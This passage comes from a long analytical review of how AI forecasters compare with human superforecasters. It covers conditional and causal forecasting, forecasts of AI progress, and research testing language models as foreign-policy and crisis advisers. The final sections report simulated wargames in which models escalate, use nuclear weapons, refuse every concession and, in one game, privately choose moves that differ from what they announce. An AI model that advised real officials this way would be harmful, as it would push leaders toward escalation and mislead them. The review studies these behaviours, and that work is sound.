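That example is weaker than it sounds, because the scores differed only slightly. When the cut came, a forecast of 92% had a Brier score of 0.0064 and a forecast of 100% scored 0. One correct forecast of 100% also does not show that certainty was justified. The Fed has only eight scheduled meetings a year, so the test covered little more than a dozen decisions. Still, superforecasters have a record of improving on the market's forecasts of Fed decisions, and the AI system did not improve on them.

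### Metaculus's Pros against bots

The Metaculus contest addresses several of Good Judgment's objections. The Pros forecast the same questions as the bots at about the same time, and they can discuss the questions. In spring 2026, ten Pros had three days for each question, and the bots, which could not see the Pros' forecasts, submitted theirs in the last hour and a half. Metaculus combined the forecasts of the ten top-ranked bots, usually by taking the median, and did the same with the Pros' forecasts.

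Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, give the bot team's average head-to-head scores, where 0 means equal accuracy:

| Contest | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
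| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 (calculated from the p-value) |

The bots showed no improvement over the first four contests. Metaculus notes that their true level could have been about −15 throughout. The gap between the bots and the Pros then nearly closed in less than a year. Good Judgment wrote in July 2026 that the Pros had won every contest by a large margin, but Metaculus had not yet published the spring result.

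The bots' summer score is the closest to the Pros so far, but it is weak evidence of further progress, since the change from spring had a p-value of 0.784. The gap between bots and Pros had a p-value of 0.935, which implies an interval almost twice as wide as the one for spring. Pooling the two contests gives an average of about −1, with an interval from roughly −4 to 2. The Pros may still have a small lead, but one as large as in 2025 is very unlikely.

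This near-tie applies to the best bots. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08.

### How the Pros can win most questions and nearly tie

In spring the Pros had the better forecast on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. The head-to-head score counts both the number of wins and their size.

If the Pros give 95% to an event, the bots give 92%, and it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.92 ÷ 0.95), or about −3. On a real question from early 2025, whether Elon Musk would attend the Super Bowl, Metaculus reports that the Pros gave 78% and the bots 20%. Musk did not attend, so the bots scored 100 × ln(0.80 ÷ 0.22), or about +129. The Pros would need about 40 wins as narrow as the first to make up for that loss.

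The Pros reasoned that Musk had gone to the two previous games and had often appeared with Donald Trump since the election. The bots gave more weight to the lack of any report that he planned to go.

In the spring, the bots scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions, −5.02 on multiple-choice questions and +3.47 on questions with a numerical answer, such as the average price of gasoline in April. There were only 9 multiple-choice and 27 numerical questions, so these differences may be noise.

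Individual Pros did better against individual bots than the Pro team did against the bot team. In spring, nine of the ten Pros scored higher than every bot. In summer, four did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. One possible reason for the difference is that the Pros could see one another's forecasts, while the bots worked separately. The Pros' errors may therefore have been more alike, in which case combining forecasts would have helped them less than it helped the bots.

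### The Metaculus Cup

Each season Metaculus also holds the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament with about 50 questions, such as who will win Nepal's elections. People took the first two places in spring 2026, and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

Bots were doing even better in the summer Cup. De Neufville reports that on August 20, with the tournament still under way, they held five of the top ten places, including first, fourth and fifth. The fall Cup runs until January 1, 2027.

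De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. De Neufville estimates that a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week.

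He also compares the Cup to an exhibition match. With about 50 questions, luck has a large effect on who finishes first. Participants on Metaculus's main site can eventually see the crowd's forecast, so a high ranking does not show that a bot would do as well without seeing it.

Ranks also depend on how many questions each person answers. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's simple bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. Among the 54 forecasters who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, it also came 33rd, in the bottom half.

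Alexander wrote in November that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on ForecastBench and in the Cup. "Equal" fits the evidence reasonably well, but neither contest yet shows a clear AI lead over the best people.

### Earlier predictions of parity

Predictions of when AI would match top forecasters varied widely. In a 2025 podcast, the election forecaster Nate Silver said it would take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen said one to two.

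The Forecasting Research Institute also asked several groups when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. In results published in February 2026, the median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among other experts and 2033 among the public. All three dates look too late, since the best system was only 0.1 points short of that score by the fall. Many respondents said the milestone would not mean much, because AI has an advantage on questions with plenty of data.

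A simple extrapolation did better. The best AI Brier score on ForecastBench had improved by 0.015 in a year, and superforecasters still led by 0.017. In early 2026, Bastani and colleagues projected that AI would match them in November 2026, with an interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

| | Projected parity | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset questions | June 2026 | AI matched superforecasters in May |
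| Market questions | August 2026 | Cassi ranked above superforecasters in July |
| Overall | November 2026 | No significant gap in July; 0.1 index points behind in the fall |

The July announcement came four months before the date in the overall projection, but it used a weaker standard. The projection was for equal scores, while the announcement was that the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Measured by the scores, AI progress was close to schedule.

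The Metaculus series would have been a poor basis for such a projection. After the contest for the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus saw no clear trend in the bots' four scores, and the latest was the worst. The bots and the Pros nearly tied in their next contest. A steady trend is easier to see on ForecastBench because it has far more questions.

### What short-term public questions can show

These contests are good evidence that AI can gather public information and estimate the chances of near-term events about as well as the best human forecasters. AI is also much faster and cheaper. Alexander says that hiring a team of superforecasters for one problem would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks.

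The results are weaker evidence about situations with little data. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment argues that people will keep an advantage there because machines rely on the past. De Neufville used to give more weight to human judgment, but now thinks people often rely on it because a full analysis would take too long, which is mostly not a problem for AI. The contests can't settle this disagreement because organizers need questions with clear public answers, and such questions tend to come with news coverage and data. About half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders already considered them nearly settled.

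Most of the results also come from forecasts only weeks or months ahead. The questions in Metaculus's spring contest all resolved between January and May. ForecastBench includes dataset questions up to ten years ahead, but it can score only those whose dates have passed. Good Judgment proposes a continuing contest with a range of time horizons, regular updates and questions from real decision makers. Such a contest would test more useful questions, but nobody could score a five-year forecast made in December 2026 until December 2031, when the system that made it will probably be long out of date.

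## Forecasts that depend on a choice, a cause or the progress of AI

Contest questions are about what will happen, not what a policy would change. So even the near-tie between bots and Pros that Wilson reports is weak evidence of how well AI can advise on a choice.

### Why a correct conditional forecast can mislead

A conditional forecast is the probability of one event given that another event happens. A causal forecast is how much an action would change the probability of an outcome, other things being equal. Alexander illustrates the difference with an election. Voters may replace a government because the economy is bad, and the economy may then stay bad for a while whoever is in power.

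Suppose the opposition wins 80 of 100 elections held in a bad economy and 20 of 100 held in a good one. Suppose also that opposition governments manage the economy better, which lowers the chance of a bad economy a year later by 10 percentage points.

| Economy at the election | Opposition wins | Bad economy a year later | Government wins | Bad economy a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 80 | 52 (65%) | 20 | 15 (75%) |
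| Good | 20 | 3 (15%) | 80 | 20 (25%) |
| All elections | 100 | 55 (55%) | 100 | 35 (35%) |

The bottom row gives the correct conditional forecasts: the economy is bad after 55% of opposition wins and 35% of government wins. But in each of the rows above, which compare elections held in the same conditions, a bad economy is 10 points less likely after an opposition win. The opposition looks worse in the bottom row because it mostly takes over in bad times. A voter who saw only that row might wrongly conclude that the opposition harms the economy.

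FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* gives an example from AI policy. The company asked Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, how likely AI was to cause an event with more than $1 billion in damage. Its forecast was 62% if the United States passed a law pausing frontier AI training before the end of 2026, and 8% if it did not. An official who saw only these numbers might think a pause would make such an event almost eight times as likely.

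The model's reasoning was instead that a hostile government would pass such a law so quickly only after a severe shock, which could also cause the damage. The model gave the law only a 1.5% chance. FutureSearch considers the answer well reasoned but thinks it addresses the wrong question.

### Attempts to get causal answers from AI

About a year before Alexander's November 2026 article, the Forecasting Research Institute found in tests that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander gives no figures but says the systems didn't seem to fully understand the concept. Models have improved a lot since then, so the gap may be smaller now. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought AI still did worse on conditional questions than top superforecasters. They were working on a new benchmark and hoped to have results within a few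 months.

These experts also suggested building a causal forecast out of many conditional ones. The table above does this with one variable, the state of the economy at the election. A forecaster could add others, such as whether the country is at war. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person to forecast but feasible for an AI system. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but he doesn't know of any study of how well it works.

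This method fails if the forecaster leaves out something important that affects both the choice and the outcome. It can also fail if the forecaster includes something that the choice itself changes. For example, if a new government improves the economy by raising business confidence, comparing only cases with the same level of confidence removes part of the effect the voter wants to know about.

FutureSearch uses a simpler method in a product for people such as grantmakers. The user supplies a grant application and lists the options, such as giving nothing, $100 or $1,000. FutureSearch prompts the system to imagine advising the donor in the room just before the decision, and to forecast the outcome under each option. The forecasts are also meant to include how other people would realistically react, since a grant may attract more funders.

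FutureSearch says this works only under four conditions:

- one specific person is deciding
- that person supplies the context
- the decision is soon
- the decision is hard to reverse

When they hold, the decision reveals little about the rest of the world. For example, a donor who chooses to give $1,000 rather than $100 this afternoon has not done so because of a national crisis. The law pausing AI training does not fit, because many people would have to agree to it. FutureSearch acknowledges that it has not fixed that example.

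The company says its system appears to work as well as an excellent human adviser. It bases this on reading the system's reasoning and has not compared the system's causal forecasts with outcomes. The accuracy record it cites is for the underlying forecaster on ordinary questions.

### Scoring causal forecasts with experiments

Researchers can score a causal forecast against the result of a randomized experiment. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024), an early and much-cited test of this kind, used GPT-4 to simulate people's responses in 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 measured effects. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, whose results could not have been in the training data, so memorization does not explain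 GPT-4's success.

But GPT-4 tended to predict effects that were too large, and correlation does not measure that error. Suppose three programs would raise vaccination rates by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6. The correlation is perfect, and the model correctly identifies the best program. But if a program must raise rates by at least 4 points to be worth its cost, an official who trusts the model will fund the second and third programs, although neither is worth its cost.

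The effects measured in survey experiments are also easier to predict than those of most policies. Survey experiments typically measure how people answer right after reading something, while a trial of a job-training program measures what participants do over months or years. A high correlation on survey experiments is therefore only weak evidence that a model could predict the results of such a trial.

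### Replaying the same world in Freeciv

Researchers can return to a saved computer game, change one thing and play on, which they cannot do with history. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) does this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations found cities, develop technologies and fight one another. The forecaster reads a report on the game at turn 60 and estimates, for example, whether a civilization will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The software then plays the game to that turn.

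To test causal forecasts, the researchers copied saved games and either switched a civilization's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. Each model forecast the same outcomes with and without being told about the change, and the researchers scored both forecasts against what happened in the changed game. All nine models did better when told about the change. Average gains ranged from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

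This suggests that the models usually adjusted their forecasts in the right direction, but it does not show that they could estimate the size of an effect. Testing that would require comparing the predicted difference between the two games with the actual one. Some of the adjustments may also have been easy, since an extra 500 gold obviously makes a large treasury more likely, at least for a while.

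Lee and colleagues also checked whether models react to the word "if" alone. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the nine, had a Brier score of 0.169 without a condition and 0.165 with a meaningless one. When the condition was the change to a republic, its score was 0.360, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. The model clearly reacted to the content of the condition, but its forecasts were poor.

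The researchers describe these tests as demonstrations. They have not yet released a set of ordinary conditional questions, so their results cannot show how much accuracy falls from ordinary to conditional to causal forecasts. They also have no useful human comparison. Ten people tried 24 questions in a pilot, and their combined forecasts were no better than spreading probability evenly over the possible answers.

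Lee and colleagues plan to replay each saved game many times with different random events. At present, a 70% forecast is judged by how one game turns out. With 1,000 replays, they could check whether the event happens in about 700 of them. They caution that, even then, skill in Freeciv may not carry over to a world of human rivals, because the game's computer players follow fixed rules and do not adapt as people would.

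### The record on AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress matter for almost any plan to prepare for takeoff, and in the past two years most of them have been too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with outcomes, including some forecasts Todd made on an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Todd expected faster progress on the first two measures below than most of the panel did.

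| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, as measured by METR | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
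| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts did somewhat better but still underestimated the speed of progress. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen. Most forecasters were right, though, that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

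Todd made two mistakes that others may have shared. Progress sped up in 2024, and Todd often forecast a pace halfway between the old one and the new one, but the new pace continued. Todd also underestimated how quickly low benchmark scores can rise. If a score doubles at regular intervals, it takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, so early progress looks slow. The general forecasting habit of giving extra weight to the status quo could have made such errors worse, because it works well on most Metaculus questions but badly on something that is changing this fast.

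There is less evidence that AI forecasters make the same mistake. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year, but most of the detailed comparisons are of human forecasters. Alexander also notes that some experts don't think AI is an exception to the usual rules of forecasting.

Some well-known forecasts predicted faster AI progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI taking over AI research within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as it described. They later raised that figure to about 75%.

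By November, however, AI was progressing faster than they had expected. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was already speeding up research as much as the scenario had projected for five months later. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, had previously given a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. All of them now thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

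Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such forecasts rely too much on benchmarks. Naam compares the length of tasks AI should be able to complete, as extrapolated from METR's benchmark, with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Todd and Naam could both be right, because AI may have improved faster than expected on well-defined tasks and still be far worse at messy real ones. Benchmark forecasts are poor evidence of how soon AI will be able to do those messy tasks, which is what matters for takeoff.

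Skill at predicting technology may not extend to its political effects. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier set of predictions by Kokotajlo. The technical predictions, such as chatbots developing into agents, mostly held up, but those about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly did not. Nardo thinks that politics and the economy will increasingly determine how AI develops, and that a good record of predicting AI capabilities will therefore become less useful.

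More recent surveys of researchers give earlier dates for human-level AI, but the shift is hard to interpret. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in one from 2023. Researchers may have learned from events, or they may have kept up an old habit of placing such AI 15 to 25 years away. Surveying the same people repeatedly can help distinguish between these explanations. The Forecasting Research Institute now does this with its panel, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how it asked members to revise forecasts they had made in the summer of 2025.

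### The 5% forecast for a Millennium Prize problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. Mathematicians had solved only one when forecasters began asking when AI would solve another. Todd reports that more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of around 2054 for AI solving an open problem of this kind.

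In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of 339 experts how likely AI was to solve such a problem or substantially assist in solving one. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median of 60% by 2040 and 10% for 2027. Todd's estimate was 7% by December 2027.

Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Alexander does not link to the forecast or give its exact wording. If it covered about six months, it implied a monthly chance more than twice as high as the one implied by the panel's forecast of 10% by the end of 2027, so the forecasters may already have taken some of the recent progress into account.

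On September 8, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which is about the equations that describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that the proof shows the equations can sometimes "blow up", or break down. On August 28, OpenAI put about 10,000 AI agents to work on the problem, and they found the solution within 88 hours, according to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

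The event happened in the ordinary sense of the words, but whether a particular question resolves Yes still depends on how its author defined a solution. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) stresses that mathematicians and AI models produced the work together. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), the mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute as experts on the subject.

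The panel's question avoids most of this difficulty because it counts substantial assistance from AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that five mathematicians from the relevant field decide whether the help was substantial. A question about the prize money would resolve differently. By early December, AI had helped to solve several of the problems, but nobody had claimed a prize, and OpenAI has said it will not seek the prize.

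A miss like this is evidence that the 5% forecast was too low, but not proof, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Suppose an observer initially thought there was an 80% chance that these forecasters were well calibrated about AI, and a 20% chance that events they call 5% likely happen 25% of the time. The solution was five times as likely in the second case, so the observer should now think there is a 56% chance that the forecasts are too low.

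That calculation assumes the observer picked out this forecast in advance, but people remember it because it failed. Among 20 independent events, each correctly given a 5% chance, there is a 64% chance that at least one will happen. The many misses in the same direction are better evidence of a bias than this single one. They are not independent, though, because faster general progress in AI would have raised scores in mathematics, programming and METR's tests together.

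Forecasters outside OpenAI also lacked important information, because the agents ran on a powerful model that the company had not released. In June, *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) had reported new results that seemed to cast doubt on AI's promise for these equations and to favor a more human approach. A low forecast was reasonable on such evidence. Better reasoning about public sources might have helped a little, but access to the company's internal results would have helped much more.

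### Long-range and rare events

AI forecasters will answer questions about the distant future. Alexander asked two of them whether Americans would catch half as many colds and other respiratory infections by 2040. FutureSearch's system took five minutes, cited 212 sources and gave a 7% probability. Preseen's gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. Alexander found the agreement encouraging, but nobody can score the forecasts until 2040, and the two systems could easily share an error because they may rely on similar models and many of the same sources.

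Short-term accuracy may not carry over to such questions. In Freeciv, the nine models had an average Brier score of 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead. Their average was 0.287 at 150 turns and 0.264 at 210 turns, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. The models read the reports almost perfectly, which suggests the difficulty was in forecasting. Models that did well on ForecastBench's dataset questions also tended to do well in Freeciv at 30 turns, with a correlation of 0.63, but at 150 turns the correlation was only 0.17.

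Forecasts of rare events are hard to score even when the events would happen soon. The two systems gave a 1% and a 2.2% chance to a US–China treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centers. If researchers collected 100 unrelated events that each had a true probability of 1%, there would be a 37% chance that none would happen. If each had a true probability of 2.2%, that chance would be 11%. It would take something like 1,000 events to distinguish the two figures reliably, yet one is more than double the other, and that difference could decide whether an effort is worth funding.

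Alexander, whose movement is funding the effort to get such a treaty, did not accept these numbers, partly because AI experts have beaten superforecasters at predicting AI. But a treaty depends mostly on politics, and Nardo finds that AI experts have a much worse record there. A better reason not to abandon the effort over these forecasts is that they estimate how likely the treaty is, while a funder needs to know how much more likely the money would make it.

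A simulation can supply many rare events quickly. In one analysis of forecasts in the strategy game Freeciv, a model forecast a range for the size of each treasury, including a level that the treasury had a 10% chance of ending up below. For the most distant dates, about half of the treasuries ended up below that level. A government that planned its reserves around such forecasts would run short far more often than it expected.

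Better forecasters may be the ones that look for such surprises. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* finds that the more accurate AI forecaster differed mainly in examining its own blind spots and considering rare, disruptive events. Human experts who reviewed the leading systems found that the systems most often misjudged political and business leaders' incentives and whether those leaders would carry out their plans. Both weaknesses matter a great deal for a question like the one about the treaty.

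Forecasters can make long-range forecasts more useful by linking them to events that people can observe soon. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to build "conditional trees", which link a distant outcome, such as a catastrophe caused by AI, to nearer events that would raise or lower its estimated probability. The aim is to find the near-term questions that are most informative about the long-term risk. An event can be a useful warning sign without causing the outcome, so correlation is enough. Researchers can check fairly soon whether the nearer events happened, but checking whether they were good warning signs will take much longer, because the links are conditional forecasts about the distant future.

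## Tests of policy analysis and crisis decisions

Policy advice can seldom be checked against events the way most forecasts eventually can, because nobody sees how the other options would have turned out. Researchers have used three other standards to judge it.

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Experts mark written work by people and AI | Whether specialists prefer the AI's work | Whether the recommended policy would succeed |
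| Models choose between fixed answers to short scenarios | Which way a model leans, and whether irrelevant details change its answer | Whether the leaning is wise |
| Models play leaders in a simulated crisis | How a model's choices develop over many turns against an opponent | How the same model would advise a real official |

### Policy work marked by experts

Expert evaluation is most informative when the experts don't know who wrote what. *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025) describes a blind test on social security policy in China. Three specialists separately ranked suggestions from human researchers and language models, presented in random order, and commented on the strengths and weaknesses of each. The specialists received no preset criteria, because a criterion such as comprehensiveness could favor either the humans or the models.

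A ranking shows which suggestion the specialists preferred, but even that suggestion may not have been good enough to use. The specialists may also share a mistaken view common in their field, and a model trained on that field's writing could rank first by repeating it.

*Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (2026) covers a more routine kind of document, in which applicants for grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) must explain how they will store and share their data. Twenty-one experts compared human-written sample plans with versions by a GPT model and a Llama model. They rated the GPT plans significantly higher than the human-written ones (p = 0.005), while their ratings of the Llama plans and the human-written ones did not differ significantly (p = 0.701).

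The experts also had to guess which plans AI had written. Only 3 of the 21 recognized the GPT version, while 15 recognized Llama's. Bias against AI writing could therefore have lowered Llama's ratings but probably had little effect on GPT's.

A data management plan is a fairly easy test because it mainly has to cover a known list of points clearly, whereas a policy memo has to recommend one course over another, often on conflicting evidence. Satisfied readers may also miss errors. A marker who reads only for the argument may rank a rent control memo first even if one of the 20 studies it cites does not exist. To catch such errors, markers would have to check the claims and citations in both the AI and human memos, since people misreport studies too.

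Some parts of policy work do have right answers. *Sci2Pol* (2025) tests models on 18 tasks involved in turning a scientific paper into a policy brief. Two people with university posts or affiliations answered a sample of the questions. On the first seven tasks, both outscored Grok-3-beta, a leading model at the time. The gap was smallest on a task where they scored 100 and 96 and the model scored 90, and largest on one where they scored 84 and 80 and the model scored 35. Each human score on these tasks is based on only 25 questions, so the smaller gaps may be noise. Models have improved a lot since then, so the larger gaps may have closed.

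### Measuring a model's leanings in foreign policy

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 short scenarios. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the AI company Scale AI. Advanced doctoral students and researchers with doctorates wrote 100 scenarios in each of four areas: escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Putting different countries into the same scenarios produced 66,473 questions.

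In one scenario, a country declares a border treaty void because it considers the terms unequal. The disputed area has important natural resources, and the country's analysts think its forces could at least match its neighbor's there. The model must advise the country either to accept that the treaty settles the matter or to occupy the area quickly and then negotiate. The scenario can be set between India and Pakistan or, less plausibly, between Germany and France.

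Some escalation questions add a third option, such as threatening force. Cooperation questions are about whether to join, break or enforce an agreement. Alliance questions are about whether to resist a rising power or respond in another way, such as by siding with it or leaving the problem to other countries.

The models differed most on escalation, the only area where the differences were statistically significant. Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B recommended force most often, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the most restrained. All seven models usually favored cooperation. The available options also affected the recommendations. Gemini 1.5 Pro often recommended force when the only alternative was not to use it, but mostly chose a threat when that was an option.

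The advice also depended on which country received it. When the models chose between two options, three of them recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but none did so for China, India or Russia. Some scenarios suited only certain countries, but Jensen and colleagues found much the same pattern when they used only scenarios common to all five. A British official might therefore get more aggressive advice than a Chinese official facing the same situation.

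These results show which way the models lean, but not whether their advice is good. Suppose two models each recommend force in 30% of scenarios, one only when an ally is under attack and the other at random. The benchmark would give them the same escalation score, although only the first might be worth consulting. A model that never recommended force would look the most peaceful, even if its advice left allies undefended.

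Jensen and colleagues say that such questions often have no objectively correct answer. They did not ask foreign policy professionals the same questions, so the results do not show whether any model is more aggressive than the people it would advise. A government could still use the method to check whether a model's answers fit the government's policy. If the policy is never to use force first, the government could write scenarios that test this and count how often the model recommends doing so.

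*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of test to the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control. It repeats each question, shuffles the order of the answers and adds framing sentences to otherwise identical scenarios. These steps help separate a model's stable leanings from its reactions to the wording, but they do not show which answer is right either.

### The first crisis simulations

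In a real crisis each side must respond to the other, but a short scenario ends after one choice. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight fictional nations over 14 turns, with the same model running all eight. Each turn, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Another model then described the consequences.

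The researchers tested five models starting from no conflict, an invasion or a cyberattack, and ran each combination ten times. They scored escalation by giving each action a weight, such as 4 for posturing, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear attack. Every model escalated at first, and none significantly de-escalated later. GPT-3.5's score rose the most, from 10.15 to 26.02 when the game began without a conflict.

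GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched a nuclear attack, and such attacks made up about 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The share was about 7% for a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. Its explanation for one launch included the words "We have it! Let's use it."

The study had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have escalated less in the same game. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, made that comparison using 214 national security experts in 48 teams. In the game, the teams advised the US president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near the Taiwan Strait. They first recommended when American forces could fire and how those forces could use a new AI weapon. After the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties, the teams had to plan a response.

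GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams in the same game, with 80 games for each setup. For 16 of the 21 possible actions, there was no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose them. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, the test could have missed real differences. The differences it did find don't show that the models chose badly, because the designers built the game to have no best action.

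The models' responses to instructions were more worrying. In some runs, the researchers left out the president's three priorities (protecting American troops, limiting damage to the fleet and avoiding escalation). GPT-3.5 was more likely to fire on the Chinese vessels when the priorities were included. Perhaps the first priority influenced its choices most, but a model that becomes more likely to fire when told that the president wants to avoid escalation is hard to rely on for advice.

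The models also failed to represent different kinds of people. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the team's choices. The simulated members rarely disagreed, even when prompted to. A government that used such a model to rehearse a cabinet debate would probably miss the disagreements it most needed to prepare for.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

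*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and longer games. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against itself, a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, the models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, which ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a number from −95 to 1000 to measure escalation, but the models saw only written descriptions.

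At least one side used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 95% of the games, and at least one side threatened an all-out nuclear attack in 76%. An all-out attack took place three times. Eight of the options were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing badly. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 seemed to play very differently when a game had a deadline. Excluding the game against itself, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. It used nuclear weapons in every deadline game. Deadlines may not explain the difference in win rate. If they had no effect, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about 6% of the time. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, and Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the two effects.

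### One turn of a game

In one game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini, each side was told that its opponent was trying to overthrow its government. The side that held more territory after 20 turns would win. By turn 19, GPT-5.2 was behind.

Each turn, the model first assesses the situation, including how far it can trust its opponent. It then forecasts the opponent's next move. Finally, it announces what it intends to do and privately chooses an action, which may differ from the announcement.

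On turn 18, GPT-5.2 had announced a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional assault. Gemini noted this gap and forecast that GPT-5.2 would again stay below the nuclear threshold. GPT-5.2 forecast that Gemini would expand its use of nuclear weapons, and GPT-5.2 announced and chose option 725, several small nuclear strikes on military targets in the disputed area, which it called a "controlled" response.

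The game then applied its accident rule, which gives a nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of rising by one to three steps, depending on how the model rates the risk of miscalculation. The opponent sees the result but does not learn that it was an accident. This time the action rose three steps, from 725 to 1000, so the limited strikes became an all-out nuclear attack, and Gemini lost.

Another of the three all-out attacks began the same way, when an accident escalated a final nuclear warning by GPT-5.2. Only Gemini chose such an attack deliberately. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post about the accident rule, takes its title from this two-to-one count. The models were willing to take great risks, but two of the all-out attacks happened because Payne's rule escalated the actions they had chosen.

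### Why the models escalated

The rules of Payne's game partly explain this, because they reward escalation. Territory moves toward the side that takes the more escalatory action, and a big enough lead wins the game outright, so refusing to make concessions is often good play. Nuclear war weakens both armies, but civilian deaths do not affect who wins. Threats against cities gain less territory until somebody has used a nuclear weapon, which gives a player a reason to use one first. The models could see the results of earlier turns, so they could have learned much of this.

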